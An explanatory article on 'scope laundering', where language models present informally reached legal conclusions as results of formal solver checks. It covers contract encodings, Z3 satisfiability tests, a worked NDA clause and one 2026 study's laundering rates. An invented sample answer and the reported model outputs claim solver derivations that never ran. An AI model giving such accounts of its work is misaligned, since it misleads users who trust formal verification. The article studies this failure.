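# Scope laundering: language models that present informal conclusions as derived from formal logic

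## Legal text as logic, and what it means to derive a conclusion

Scope laundering occurs when a language model reaches a conclusion informally and presents it as if formal logic had produced it. The term comes from research on contracts. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) listed it among three recurring failures in how language models reason about contract clauses. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, then described it more fully and measured it. Typically, a model is given a clause from a non-disclosure agreement, written as logical formulas, and answers that some further statement follows from the clause. A solver, a program that computes by fixed rules what follows from a set of formulas, then finds that the statement does not follow from those formulas.

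The error there is hard to see without knowing why people write law as formulas and when one formula follows from others.

### Why people write law as logic

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) recounts how Layman Allen, an American legal scholar, used a hand-made truth table in 1957 to prove that his formalized version of part of the US Internal Revenue Code was equivalent to the law itself. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early program, which translated a large part of the 1981 act into rules that the programming language Prolog can execute. Such a translation, whether of a statute, a contract clause or the facts of a case, is called an encoding.

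Section 1(1) of the act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or has settled in the country. Half of that rule, in a notation close to Prolog's, looks like this:

    citizen(x)  if  born_in_UK(x)
                and born_on(x, y)
                and on_or_after_commencement(y)
                and parent(z, x)
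                and citizen_on(z, y)

Prolog works backwards from a question. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, the engine finds a rule with a matching conclusion, turns the rule's conditions into new questions, and repeats this until it reaches stored facts or has to prompt the user. In the paper's sample session, the user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father, along with some facts about William. The program outputs that Peter is a citizen and, on request, lists the rules it used.

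Sergot and colleagues wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and hoped drafters could also test legislation this way before it came into force. They said they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. They also acknowledged that although a theorem prover derives consequences from axioms rigorously, nobody has an equally rigorous way to justify the axioms, and they arrived at theirs by trial and error. Every later encoding has the same limit.

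Tax law suits this treatment because so much of it is calculation. In 2020 Nils Holzenberger, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme published SARA, a test set built from nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 hand-written cases about taxpayers. They first edited the sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, which real statutes seldom are, and then translated the sections and cases into Prolog by hand. With those translations a Prolog engine solves the cases trivially, as *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) points out, but the cases are much harder for language models.

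In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present a programming language designed for the way legislation is often drafted, with the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes much later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts the profit from selling one's home. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, the next raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exemption if the seller already used it on a different sale within the past two years, so a reader who stops early can get the wrong answer. Catala lets the programmer write the general rule and its exceptions in the order of the statute, and the compiled program determines which applies. While encoding French family benefits, Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation, which suggests that the exercise is useful. The project has since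 run two proofs of concept, with the French family-benefits fund and the tax authority, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*. In their introductory book, Catala's developers urge caution about automating anything other than tax and social benefits.

Encodings also differ in how they handle missing information. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. This works well for most exceptions in the nationality act: if the program cannot prove that an exception covers Peter, it assumes that the exception doesn't. But it fails for some abandoned babies. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. When both parents are unknown, a program that reads every "not" as "cannot prove" treats the lack of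 proof that either parent qualifies as proof that neither does, so it fails to recognize as citizens the infants the section protects. Sergot and colleagues had to work around this by hand. Wang and colleagues, in their study of contracts, use full first-order logic, which leaves a statement open when neither it nor its negation can be proved.

### Satisfiability and the three labels

First-order logic uses variables and names to refer to things, and predicates to describe them. It has the connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and two quantifiers, ∀x for "every x" and ∃x for "there is an x". "Every copy goes back" becomes ∀x (Copy(x) → Returned(x)). Such a formula is true or false only relative to an imagined world, which specifies which things exist and which predicates hold of them. A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one world makes all of them true,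 and unsatisfiable if no world does.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for such a world. It has arithmetic and similar theories built in, so nobody needs to write a rule stating that three years is longer than two. Wang and colleagues used Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research. If Z3 returns "sat", it can usually supply a world that satisfies the formulas. If it returns "unsat", no world of any size satisfies them, which is a much stronger result. Z3 can also return "unknown", because no program can settle every question in first-order logic. An "unknown" is a failure to answer and should not be counted as "neutral".

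Let P stand for the premise, meaning the legal text taken as given, and H for the hypothesis, the statement to test against it. Both 2026 papers define three labels through two checks:

- Entailment: P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable.
- Contradiction: P ∧ H is unsatisfiable.
- Neutral: neither of these holds.

The entailment check looks for a world in which the text is true and the hypothesis is false. If there is none, the text entails the hypothesis. The contradiction check looks for a world in which both are true, and if there is none, they contradict each other. In one of the study's examples of contradiction, a clause requires the recipient to promptly return all tangible information and confirm the destruction of everything held electronically, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some of the information. The neutral label covers hypotheses on a different subject from the clause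 as well as hypotheses that the clause very nearly supports.

The definitions fail if P is inconsistent. Suppose an encoding of a clause mistakenly states both that the recipient returned every copy and that it kept one. No world satisfies P, so for any H, no world satisfies P ∧ ¬H or P ∧ H. Every hypothesis is then both entailed and contradicted, and a program that runs the entailment check first will report entailment for all of them. The program therefore needs to check that P is consistent before the other two checks are meaningful. Wang and colleagues ran this consistency check and counted solver code that failed it as invalid.

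A less obvious problem arises when a world contains too little. The formula ∀x (Copy(x) → Returned(x)) is true in a world without any copies, because nothing there could break the rule. So is ∀x (Copy(x) → ¬Returned(x)), "no copy goes back". Most people would call the two formulas contradictory, but a world with no copies satisfies both, so the solver's label comes out neutral. Adding ∃x Copy(x), "there is at least one copy", fixes this, though the contract may never say that a copy exists. Wang and colleagues therefore told the models that wrote their encodings to rule out solutions that work only because nothing exists.

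### A clause worked by hand

One pair from the study is short enough to work through on paper. The premise is that the recipient shall not use confidential information for any purpose except the one for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient shall not use it for any purpose except those stated in the agreement.

The word "shall" calls for a decision, since plain first-order logic has no sign for duties. (Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, and suggest deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as a remedy.) The simplest course is to let the formulas describe what happens when the recipient behaves. H then follows from P if everyone who keeps to P also keeps to H. Four predicates are enough:

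- C(x): x is confidential information
- U(x, p): the recipient uses x for purpose p
- D(x, p): the other party disclosed x for purpose p
- S(p): the agreement states purpose p

With these, one reasonable encoding is:

    P:   ∀x ∀p ((C(x) ∧ U(x, p)) → D(x, p))
    H:   ∀x ∀p ((C(x) ∧ U(x, p)) → S(p))

The entailment check needs the negation of H. To deny that every use has a stated purpose is to claim that some use does not:

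    ¬H:  ∃x ∃p (C(x) ∧ U(x, p) ∧ ¬S(p))

P and ¬H are both true in a world that contains only a customer list *a* and a purpose *b* (evaluating a merger). In this world C(a), U(a, b) and D(a, b) are true, and everything else is false, including S(b). P applies to every choice of x and p. For x = a and p = b, the "if" part and D(a, b) are both true, so the rule holds. For the other three combinations U is false, so the "if" part is false and the rule holds automatically. P is therefore true. ¬H is also true, because the list is confidential, the recipient uses it for *b*, and the agreement does not state *b*. This world, which logicians call a countermodel, shows that P ∧ ¬H is satisfiable, so the label cannot be entailment.

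Suppose a company hands over its customer list at a meeting and explains that the list is for evaluating a merger. The agreement never mentions mergers. If the recipient uses the list only to evaluate the merger, it satisfies the premise but violates the hypothesis.

The contradiction check uses the same world, except that S(b) is now true, meaning that the agreement mentions the merger. P still holds and H now holds as well, so P ∧ H is also satisfiable. The result doesn't depend on an empty world, since this one contains a list and a use. Neither check gives "unsatisfiable", so the label is neutral. Wang and colleagues also label the pair neutral, reasoning that entailment would need the further assumption that the agreement defines the disclosure purpose.

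Confirming that an entailment fails takes much less work than confirming that it holds. A single countermodel refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by hand, whereas establishing entailment requires showing that no possible world makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

### An answer that claims a proof

Suppose that a language model receives P and H as formulas and has to supply the label. The following answer is invented, for illustration:

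> P entails H, since P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable. The recipient may use the information only for the permitted purpose, so it cannot use it for a purpose outside the agreement.

This is a reasonable reading of the contract, and a lawyer might well agree with it. But "unsatisfiable", in the first sentence, is a claim about all possible worlds, and the world with the customer list is a counterexample. Nothing in the formulas connects D, the purpose of disclosure, with S, the purposes in the agreement. The phrase "permitted purpose" treats the two as the same, and the conclusion comes from that phrase, not from P. This is scope laundering, because the answer presents a conclusion reached informally as if a logical check had derived it from the encoding.

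Wang and Gilpin distinguish scope laundering from assumption injection, in which the reasoning silently fills a gap with an inference that the text does not state. The invented answer injects an assumption when it merges the two purposes, and it launders the result when it calls the formula unsatisfiable. If the answer had read "the formulas leave this open, but the parties probably meant the purposes in the agreement", it would have interpreted the contract the same way without scope laundering.

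Wang and colleagues prompted each model to classify the pair by running the solver. They use "scope laundering" for cases that can be counted, where a model reported entailment or contradiction without executing any code and actual execution gave neutral. They found this pattern in all five models they tested. Wang and Gilpin's definition is broader and covers any informal conclusion presented as formally grounded. For example, a model might guess "neutral" for the disclosure clause and claim that both checks came back satisfiable when it had run neither. That is laundering under the broader definition, but a count of differing labels would miss it because the label is correct.

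### Who answers, and from what

A one-word label such as "entailment" can come out of three quite different arrangements, and the word alone gives no clue as to which.

The model may answer from the text by reading the clause and the hypothesis in English and picking a label, which requires no formulas. In model-run reasoning, the model reads the encoding and states the result itself, as in the invented answer above. In solver-run reasoning, a program such as Z3 runs on the encoding, and the program's result is the answer.

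Wang and colleagues tried all three on the same contract examples. The comparison relevant to scope laundering is between model-run and solver-run reasoning, because both use the same encoding. If the model answers entailment and Z3 returns neutral, a bad translation from English cannot by itself explain the difference, provided that the code Z3 ran matches the formulas the model was given. A case where the two give different answers for the same encoding is a mismatch.

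On SARA, Jurayj and colleagues compare a model that calculates the tax from the plain text with a Prolog engine that executes a program the model has written. They leave out model-run reasoning. They also vary how much of the program the model writes, which matters because the engine computes from whatever encoding it receives. In one set-up, the model translates both the statutes and the facts of the case into Prolog, a task researchers call autoformalization. In another, it translates only the facts, and the engine loads the statutes from SARA's hand-made encoding. If the program fails to run or takes longer than ten seconds, the system gives no answer.

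## The view that only running the solver supports a claim of derivation

Wang and colleagues regard model-run and solver-run reasoning as different in kind, even when both produce the same label. They hold that a conclusion is derived from an encoding only if something, in their study the solver Z3, computed it from that encoding. A model may reach the right label some other way, and the label may even be sound legal advice, but an answer that presents it as the outcome of a solver run describes a run that didn't happen.

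Claiming a derivation without running the solver is like reporting a blood test that nobody ran. A doctor who sees a pale patient may correctly guess that she is anaemic. But if the laboratory then reports a haemoglobin reading without testing her blood, the doctor's correct guess does not make the report true. The next doctor will also rely on that reading far more than on a colleague's hunch.

### What a solver run adds

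The main reason to trust a solver's answer is that it depends only on the formulas. Z3 works on them by rules that preserve truth, so (bugs aside) its answer would stay the same if someone replaced the predicate D in the disclosure clause with a meaningless string throughout. A language model also has whatever it learned in training about non-disclosure agreements, and a predicate name like DisclosedForPurpose is enough to trigger that knowledge. Wang and colleagues encouraged their models to use readable predicates. This helps a lawyer check the encoding, but it also lets a model more or less reconstruct the English clause from the logic and answer from the clause, and nobody can tell from the label whether it did so.

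In the cases the study counts as scope laundering, the model claimed too much. Each case should therefore come with a counterexample to the reported label, like the world with the customer list, provided that the model and Z3 used the same encoding and Z3 did not return "unknown". People have much less room to disagree about whether a given set of formulas has a solution than about what a contract means.

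A model that thinks the disclosure clause does support the hypothesis has an honest way to get there. It can add the missing premise to the encoding, as a formula stating that every purpose of disclosure is a purpose in the agreement:

    B:   ∀x ∀p (D(x, p) → S(p))

Suppose the recipient uses confidential item x for purpose p. P implies D(x, p), and B then implies S(p), so under P and B every use has a stated purpose. P ∧ B ∧ ¬H is therefore unsatisfiable, and the label changes from neutral to entailment. The new label is derived, and the assumption behind it is written on its own line, which a lawyer can accept or strike out. A laundered answer depends on the same assumption without stating it. Wang and colleagues describe the contrast in general terms, writing that models resolve ambiguity by adding assumptions, while formal methods expose it by not reaching a conclusion.

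This matters more in law than it might elsewhere, because the formal machinery is meant to reduce how much a lawyer has to re-read. In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues warn that users may take symbolic outputs to be infallible just because they look formal. The warning is about real solver output, whose value depends on the translation into logic. It applies more strongly to output that only resembles a solver's, because the reader has even less reason to trust it but trusts it just as much.

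Running the solver also takes little time, at least for short texts. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used Z3 to check whether pairs of formulas were logically equivalent, by searching for an interpretation under which the two differ, and every query finished in under a second. They gave the solver a fixed vocabulary for each subject area, which probably made the queries easier than they would be in arbitrary first-order logic. Still, a system seems to gain little by skipping the run for a single contract clause.

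The view holds only that "this follows from these formulas" is a claim about the formulas, and that a computation on the formulas is what supports it. It does not imply that Z3's result is correct about the contract.

### From the May paper to the June study

Wang and Gilpin published their May paper in Bloomberg LSLLAI 2026. The June study measures scope laundering by comparing the models' labels with Z3's. It also names two other failure modes, implicit constraint blindness and program synthesis failures.

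The June study contradicts itself on one word of the definition. According to the abstract, models report "solver-inconsistent" classifications without executing the underlying formal reasoning. The section that defines the term calls the same outputs "solver-consistent". The next sentence of that section settles which one fits: the model answers entailment or contradiction, and actual execution gives neutral. Those answers disagree with the solver, so "solver-inconsistent" is the right word for the data. (The other word could perhaps mean "phrased as a solver's output would be", but few readers will take it that way.)

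The slip does reflect a real consequence of the position. If derivation depends on whether a computation took place, then an answer given without running the solver is no more derived when it happens to agree with Z3 than when it disagrees, even though the study counts only the disagreements.

Wang and colleagues posted the study on 15 June 2026. In an accompanying note, they said that the AI4Law workshop at ICML had accepted it, that it was under review at COLM 2026, a conference on language models, with an average score of 6.25 from four reviewers, and that the posted text already answered most of those reviews. ICML's programme also lists a paper with a nearly identical title, *On the Faithfulness and Failure Modes of LLM Autoformalization*. In its abstract, Wang and colleagues do not use the term scope laundering and say the main difficulty is the lack of a clear boundary between valid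 inference and unjustified assumption. As of early October 2026, the June text appears to be the only posted version. It links to no data or code, and no independent replication seems to have appeared, so the figures below rest on one team's work.

### How the study worked

The material comes from ContractNLI, a data set that Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning built in 2021 from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Wang and colleagues chose it because most tests of logical reasoning use sentences simpler than those in contracts, such as one about coffee drinkers who depend on caffeine. Each item pairs a premise from an agreement with a hypothesis. ContractNLI's own labels reflect how a reader would interpret the contract, so the team relabelled 400 pairs by hand under the strict definitions of entailment, contradiction and neutral. Most of the labels they changed became neutral. Two annotators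 agreed on 81% of the labels they compared, and a logician settled the rest.

They then wrote variants of some pairs they had labelled neutral for lack of information, which brought the total to 610. In one pair, the clause covers all disclosed information, whatever form it is disclosed or recorded in, and the hypothesis is that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information. Many readers would call this entailed, but they label it neutral because the clause contains no statement that speech is one of those forms. The variant replaces "verbally conveyed" with "recorded", and they label it entailment. The two hypotheses are nearly identical and differ mainly in whether the text supplies the last step, so a model that judges by general plausibility should have trouble telling them apart.

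The five models were GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen2.5 72B. They vary widely in size and age, from a small 2024 Llama model to a 2026 Claude model. The tables label GPT-OSS-120B "GPT" and in one place "ChatGPT", although it is an open-weight model and not the one used in ChatGPT.

Each model produced its own encodings, in four stages:

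1. It picked out the parts of the premise that bear on the hypothesis. This follows a habit of legal training known as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), and it spares the model from translating a long passage whole.
2. It matched expressions that mean the same thing. A clause may speak of the "Recipient" and the hypothesis of the "Receiving Party". To Z3, two predicates with different names are unrelated unless a formula connects them, so without this stage a great many pairs would come out neutral for no good reason.
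3. It translated the premise and the hypothesis into first-order logic. The prompt also asked it to write down, as explicit formulas, the assumptions that the contract setting supplies.
4. It applied some global constraints, among them the ban on solutions that work only because nothing exists, and the preference for readable predicates.

The request in stage 3 strengthens the case against laundering because it explicitly invited the models to state bridging assumptions such as B. A model that left an assumption out of the encoding and then answered as though the encoding contained it had a chance to state it and did not.

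For the solver runs, the models also had to write Python code that calls Z3, and much of it failed at first. Wang and colleagues sent the faulty code and the error message back to the model that had written it for correction, up to three times. They marked a case invalid if the code still failed after the third round, if the model returned no code or unreadable output, or if the premise contradicted itself.

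They collected labels in four ways:

- Simple: the model reads the English text, with the annotators' own guidelines as its prompt, and picks a label. The guidelines tell it to rely on the premise alone. If a provider may terminate an agreement, for example, the hypothesis that it must give advance notice is neutral, however usual such notice may be.
- Structured: the model receives the prompt for formal reasoning but gives a label directly.
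- Model-run reasoning: the model has the encoding, and the prompt asks it to classify the pair by running the solver.
- Solver-run reasoning: Z3 runs on the encoding, and its result is the label.

Wang and colleagues are unclear about how the models reasoned. In one passage the model classifies "by running the solver", in another it reasons directly over the formulas, and they do not report giving the models a tool for executing code. A model without such a tool could not have done what the prompt asked. On their view, this would explain the behaviour but not excuse it, since the model could still have answered that it had not run anything.

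### Accuracy and laundering rates

The published accuracies, measured against the human labels, are these:

| Model | Simple | Structured | Model-run | Solver-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

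Wang and colleagues give a baseline of 48% for a program that always answers with the most common label. Reasoning run through a solver scores below that baseline for DeepSeek and Llama and barely reaches it for Qwen.

They summarize the table as showing that formal structure improves accuracy and that model-run reasoning does best. That is true of Claude, Qwen and Llama, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS scored highest with the simple prompt, GPT-OSS by less than a point. The structured prompt without formulas did worse than the simple one for every model. Model-run reasoning beat solver-run reasoning in all five, by between 5 points (GPT-OSS) and almost 21 (Qwen).

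People who want the solver run answer that the models' higher accuracy without Z3 doesn't show that their conclusions were derived, because the benchmark labels describe the contract text, while a claim of derivation concerns the encoding. An answer can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose a clause requires the return of all documents and copies, but the model's encoding accidentally omits the copies. The hypothesis is that the recipient must return copies, and the human label is entailment. Z3 returns neutral, which is correct for those formulas, but the benchmark marks it wrong. The model still has a fair idea of what such clauses contain, so it answers entailment, and the benchmark marks it right. That answer is right about the contract, but if the model presents it as the result of a satisfiability check on the encoding, it is laundering the answer, and the scoring rewards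 this. High accuracy in the model-run column is therefore compatible with a good deal of laundering.

The direction of the errors partly fits this account. With the simple prompt, the models wrongly called neutral pairs entailed in 12.1% (DeepSeek) to 30.4% (Llama) of all cases. With Z3, the range fell to 1.1% to 12.6%. The opposite error, calling an entailed pair neutral, rose from a range of 1.3% to 9.8% with the simple prompt to 5.4% to 27.3% with Z3. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the solver's conservatism, since Z3 does not supply premises that the encoding lacks. Some of the drop in the first error may instead occur because invalid programs give no label and so cannot give a wrong one. The models rarely confused entailment with contradiction (at most 2.5% of cases under every method), so nearly all the difficulty lies in deciding whether the text provides enough information.

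The study's best-known result is its laundering rates, which ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%, so anyone who quotes the higher figure should also quote the lower one. Wang and colleagues report only that the rates for Claude, DeepSeek and Llama fall between those for GPT-OSS and Qwen, and they do not state exactly which cases each percentage is based on.

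GPT-OSS has the lowest laundering rate and the smallest gap between model-run and solver-run accuracy, while Qwen has the highest rate and the largest gap. One would expect this if the extra accuracy came from assumptions outside the encoding, though two models are weak evidence. Even GPT-OSS's rate would be serious in practice. If it is a share of all answers, then out of a hundred answers a lawyer received labelled as formally checked, about fifteen would assert an entailment or a contradiction where the formulas establish neither.

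### Missed constraints and broken programs

Sometimes the model claims too little. Wang and colleagues use "implicit constraint blindness" for cases where Z3 correctly returns entailment or contradiction and the model, looking at the same formulas, fails to. They trace it to constraints that the formulas contain in an indirect form, such as a universal statement inside an existential one. They print no example, but a formula of this shape would qualify:

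    ∃r (Recipient(r) ∧ ∀x (Copy(x) → Returns(r, x)))

The formula means that some recipient returns every copy. Because the inner ∀x covers all copies, the formula entails that every copy has someone who returns it, and it contradicts the hypothesis that there is a copy that nobody returns. A hasty reader who sees "there is a recipient" takes the formula to be only about who exists and misses both results. Z3 finds them mechanically, whereas a model has to take the inner quantifier into account.

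The rates here are much lower, from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude. The two counts use different tests, so the gap doesn't establish that models overclaim far more often than they overlook. Blindness, unlike laundering, is counted only when Z3 agrees with the human label. Claude's rate may also be the highest partly because of its code, since a model whose programs always run gives Z3 more chances to be right where the model is wrong.

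Blindness is rare, but it is useful evidence for the view that only a solver run supports a claim of derivation. Laundering alone could suggest that models read the formulas correctly and then add common sense. Blindness suggests that they sometimes misread the formulas, and in those cases sensible legal background would not justify the claim to have derived the answer.

Program synthesis failures are a more ordinary problem, and they affect the solver's side of the comparison. Z3 requires every object to belong to a declared sort, such as "person" or "document", and rejects a formula that puts a document where a predicate expects a person. Mismatched sorts were the commonest fault in Claude's programs, with an occasional syntax error. DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen also misused quantifiers and referred to variables outside the formulas that introduced them. Llama mixed Python with SMT-LIB, the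 solvers' own input language, and often produced nothing that would run. After the repair rounds, the invalid share was 0% for Claude, 6.1% for GPT-OSS, 15.6% for Qwen, 23.6% for DeepSeek and 28.7% for Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's clean record to more exposure to Z3 code in training, which is plausible but untested. (They also give 25.5% as the share of Claude's programs with errors, but in the appendix the same figure is its share of wrong labels.)

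So a team that insists on solver runs has to accept that some models will often fail to produce one, and it has to be careful about how it repairs the failures. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that some programs still did not run after three rounds and had to be corrected by hand. In a differently worded draft on Wang's website, they call the solver results a preliminary experiment, "indicative rather than conclusive", for this reason. The posted version drops that caution. It seems worth keeping, because the laundering rates depend on the solver's labels, and if a person edited the program, Z3 may not have run quite the same encoding that was in the model's context.

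### Meeting the standard

Language models can learn to run a solver before they answer, as this view requires. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write complete SMT-LIB programs, send them to Z3, read the result, repair the encoding and only then answer. They tested each model family on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. For a model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, training raised accuracy per attempt from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. The trained model also made an average of 2.52 solver calls instead of 4.10 and wrote about a third less text.

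Unlike a laundered answer, the output of these agents includes a program that anyone can run again. The result also weakens the idea that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and real solver use, as there appeared to be in the contract study. The models in that study were general-purpose systems without this training, and real contract language may be harder to encode than most benchmark problems. Ganguly and colleagues also assessed the quality of the programs separately from the answers, because a successful solver run does not guarantee a faithful encoding.

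Running the solver honestly still gives "neutral" for many contract questions, which is of little help to a client. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver then look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer to entailment or contradiction. They call these sets minimal correction subsets, a term solver researchers normally use for the formulas one must remove to make a contradictory set consistent. The system would show the assumptions to a lawyer, who would decide whether to accept them. For the disclosure clause, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states all the purposes for which the other party disclosed the information.

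## The view that a language model can do the solver's work

In 2023 and 2024 several research groups responded to broken solver programs by having the language model do the deduction as well, instead of getting it to write better code. They did this for practical reasons, because a solver stops at a missing bracket and uses only the formulas it receives, whereas a language model can work despite the error, fill in common knowledge, and answer without executable code. The model often gets more questions right too, as it did in the contract study.

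These groups were reacting to the design used in *Logic-LM* (2023), in which a model translates a problem into a symbolic language, a solver computes the answer, and a model or a set of fixed rules turns the result back into English. The reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* that any parsing error stops the solver from running, so the user gets no answer.

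Some problems remain even when the program runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Hypothetical Deduction in Logical Inference*, give the example of A being east of B and C being west of B, with the question whether A is east of C. A line-by-line translation produces E(A, B) and W(C, B), and the solver has to prove E(A, C). It returns "uncertain", because no formula tells it that west is the opposite of east or that "east of" carries over from one pair to the next. Two more formulas would fix this:

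    W(C, B) → E(B, C)
    (E(A, B) ∧ E(B, C)) → E(A, C)

But someone has to think of the missing premises, and a language model, like any reader, supplies them without being asked. The disclosure clause has the same kind of gap, though nobody would dispute the premises missing here, at least on a flat map.

Solvers cannot handle some other questions at all. Z3 returns "unknown" for the constraint 2^x = 3, which a person can solve with logarithms. An exam question about which option would best strengthen an argument has no obvious translation into a satisfiability check.

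### How the methods work

The most literal version is logic code simulation, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Pretend Solvers?*, introduced. The model receives a finished solver program and predicts whether it would output "sat" or "unsat", without running it. Their prompt, Dual Chains of Logic, has four steps. The model lists the variables and constraints. It then supposes that the answer is "sat" and looks for values that work, supposes that the answer is "unsat" and looks for constraints that conflict, and finally picks the more convincing of the two attempts. One of their examples has these constraints:

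    y = x + 1
    ∀y (y ≤ 0 → x > y)

A model that substitutes x + 1 for y in the second line gets x > x + 1 and answers "unsat". But the y after ∀ is a separate variable with the same name, and x = 2, y = 3 satisfies both lines. Requiring the model to look for values could expose this mistake.

Feng and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. A deductive solver reaches its answer by applying a series of rules, in steps that users normally never see. The team extracted these steps, cleaned them up and fine-tuned a model, LoGiPT, on them. Given a question, LoGiPT writes out solver-style reasoning itself, so there is no separate program where parsing can fail. On two public sets of deduction problems, it outperformed pipelines with a real solver, as well as ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted with a few examples.

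Symbolic chain-of-thought, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds on the common practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, but makes those steps formal. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes the model as generating them one after another, without a solver, to stay faithful to the context and its logical constraints. On the disclosure clause, such a chain might assume C(a) and U(a, b), apply the premise, and obtain D(a, b). It should stop there, since no rule leads from D to S. If the model writes S(b) on the next line anyway, it has made up a step that looks just like the others.

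LINA, a method by Li and colleagues, mixes first-order logic and English. The model condenses the text, translates the sentences that are easy to formalize into first-order logic, and keeps the rest in English along with the definitions of the predicates. It turns each answer option into a hypothesis, assumes the hypothesis, and derives a consequence from it. A supervisor, also a language model, checks that step. If the consequence contradicts the text, the hypothesis is false. If the text supports the consequence, LINA treats the hypothesis as proved. Otherwise the consequence becomes the new hypothesis and the loop continues, up to a fixed number of steps.

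The published rule for proving a hypothesis is unsound, although the rule for refuting one is sound. Suppose a contract requires the recipient to return every copy, and the hypothesis is that the recipient returns every copy and pays the courier. The contract supports one consequence of the hypothesis, that the recipient returns every copy, so the rule accepts the whole hypothesis even though the contract doesn't mention a courier. In a multiple-choice exam this may do little harm, because only one option is right and a final vote decides between the remaining options. With a contract, the rule would give "entailment" where a solver gives "neutral".

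Li and colleagues also prove that LINA can identify false options in a finite number of steps. The proof treats reasoning as a search along correct logical links, so it doesn't cover a model that follows a link that doesn't exist. The supervisor is supposed to catch such mistakes. But *SymStep* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for having a model check its own steps, because the model can overlook its own mistakes. This criticism seems to apply to LINA's supervisor as well.

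Still, LINA scores well. On FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems written by experts, it reached 93.1% with GPT-4o, compared with 86.7% for ordinary chain-of-thought and 78.5% for LINC, a method that sends the formulas to a theorem prover. The 24-point lead over LINC reported in the abstract was with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On ProofWriter, whose problems are machine-generated and highly regular, SatLM, a Z3-based method, scored slightly higher than LINA.

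Li and colleagues also tested LINA with the English removed, so that the model had only formulas. Accuracy fell by under 3 points on FOLIO and by 12 points on LogiQA, a harder set of civil-service exam questions. They caution that the model can still infer the meaning of a predicate such as DrinkRegularly(x, coffee) from its name, which they consider hard to avoid. So this test does not show that the model reasoned from the logic alone.

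### The ProntoQA comparison

The most striking figure in favour of simulation is from Chen and colleagues, who report 75.80% accuracy on ProntoQA against 61.00% for Logic-LM with a real solver. ProntoQA consists of artificial true-or-false puzzles, and they used 500 that take five steps of deduction. Almost all of Logic-LM's programs ran, so failed execution does not explain its low score. Their full results are less favourable to simulation:

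| What the model or solver worked from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English, immediate answer | 51.2% |
| English, chain-of-thought | 72.0% |
| English, chain-of-thought while also writing code | 76.8% |
| Generated code, run by a solver (Logic-LM) | 61.0% |
| Generated code only, simulated by the model | 50.2% |
| English and generated code, simulated by the model | 75.8% |

The model that scored 75.8% was given the original English along with the code. With the code alone, it scored 50.2%, which is about chance on true-or-false questions and well below the solver. A model that reasoned from the English and wrote code along the way did slightly better than the best simulation, so the simulation's accuracy probably came mostly from the English. Chen and colleagues do not state which model produced these figures, and elsewhere they cite 83.2% as the reported accuracy for GPT-4 when its translations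 are executed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simulating solver code is more accurate than running it.

Their other experiments are more relevant to scope laundering because the right answer is the program's correct output. GPT-4 Turbo with the dual prompt scored 86.0% on 31 examples from a Z3 tutorial and 83.5% on 85 from Z3's own test files. These programs average fewer than ten lines. On 102 harder programs, mostly from industrial software and averaging about 14 lines, it scored 58.8%, while Z3 solved 97.1% and returned "unknown" for the rest. Models have improved a lot since early 2024, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the mistakes are still instructive. Given x = 1 and x > y, a model might try y = 2, find that it fails and report "unsat", although y = 0 works. In other cases it found values that satisfied every constraint but still answered "unsat".

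Chen and colleagues also tested tolerance for syntax errors by putting four kinds of mistake in ten programs each. Accuracy with ordinary chain-of-thought fell by about 40%, but with the dual prompt it barely changed. One kind of mistake was a misspelled variable, such as xl for x1. A model that corrects the typo predicts the output of a program that nobody has written down, though this is useful if the correction is right. If the program declares both names, they are separate variables, and treating them as one adds an assumption.

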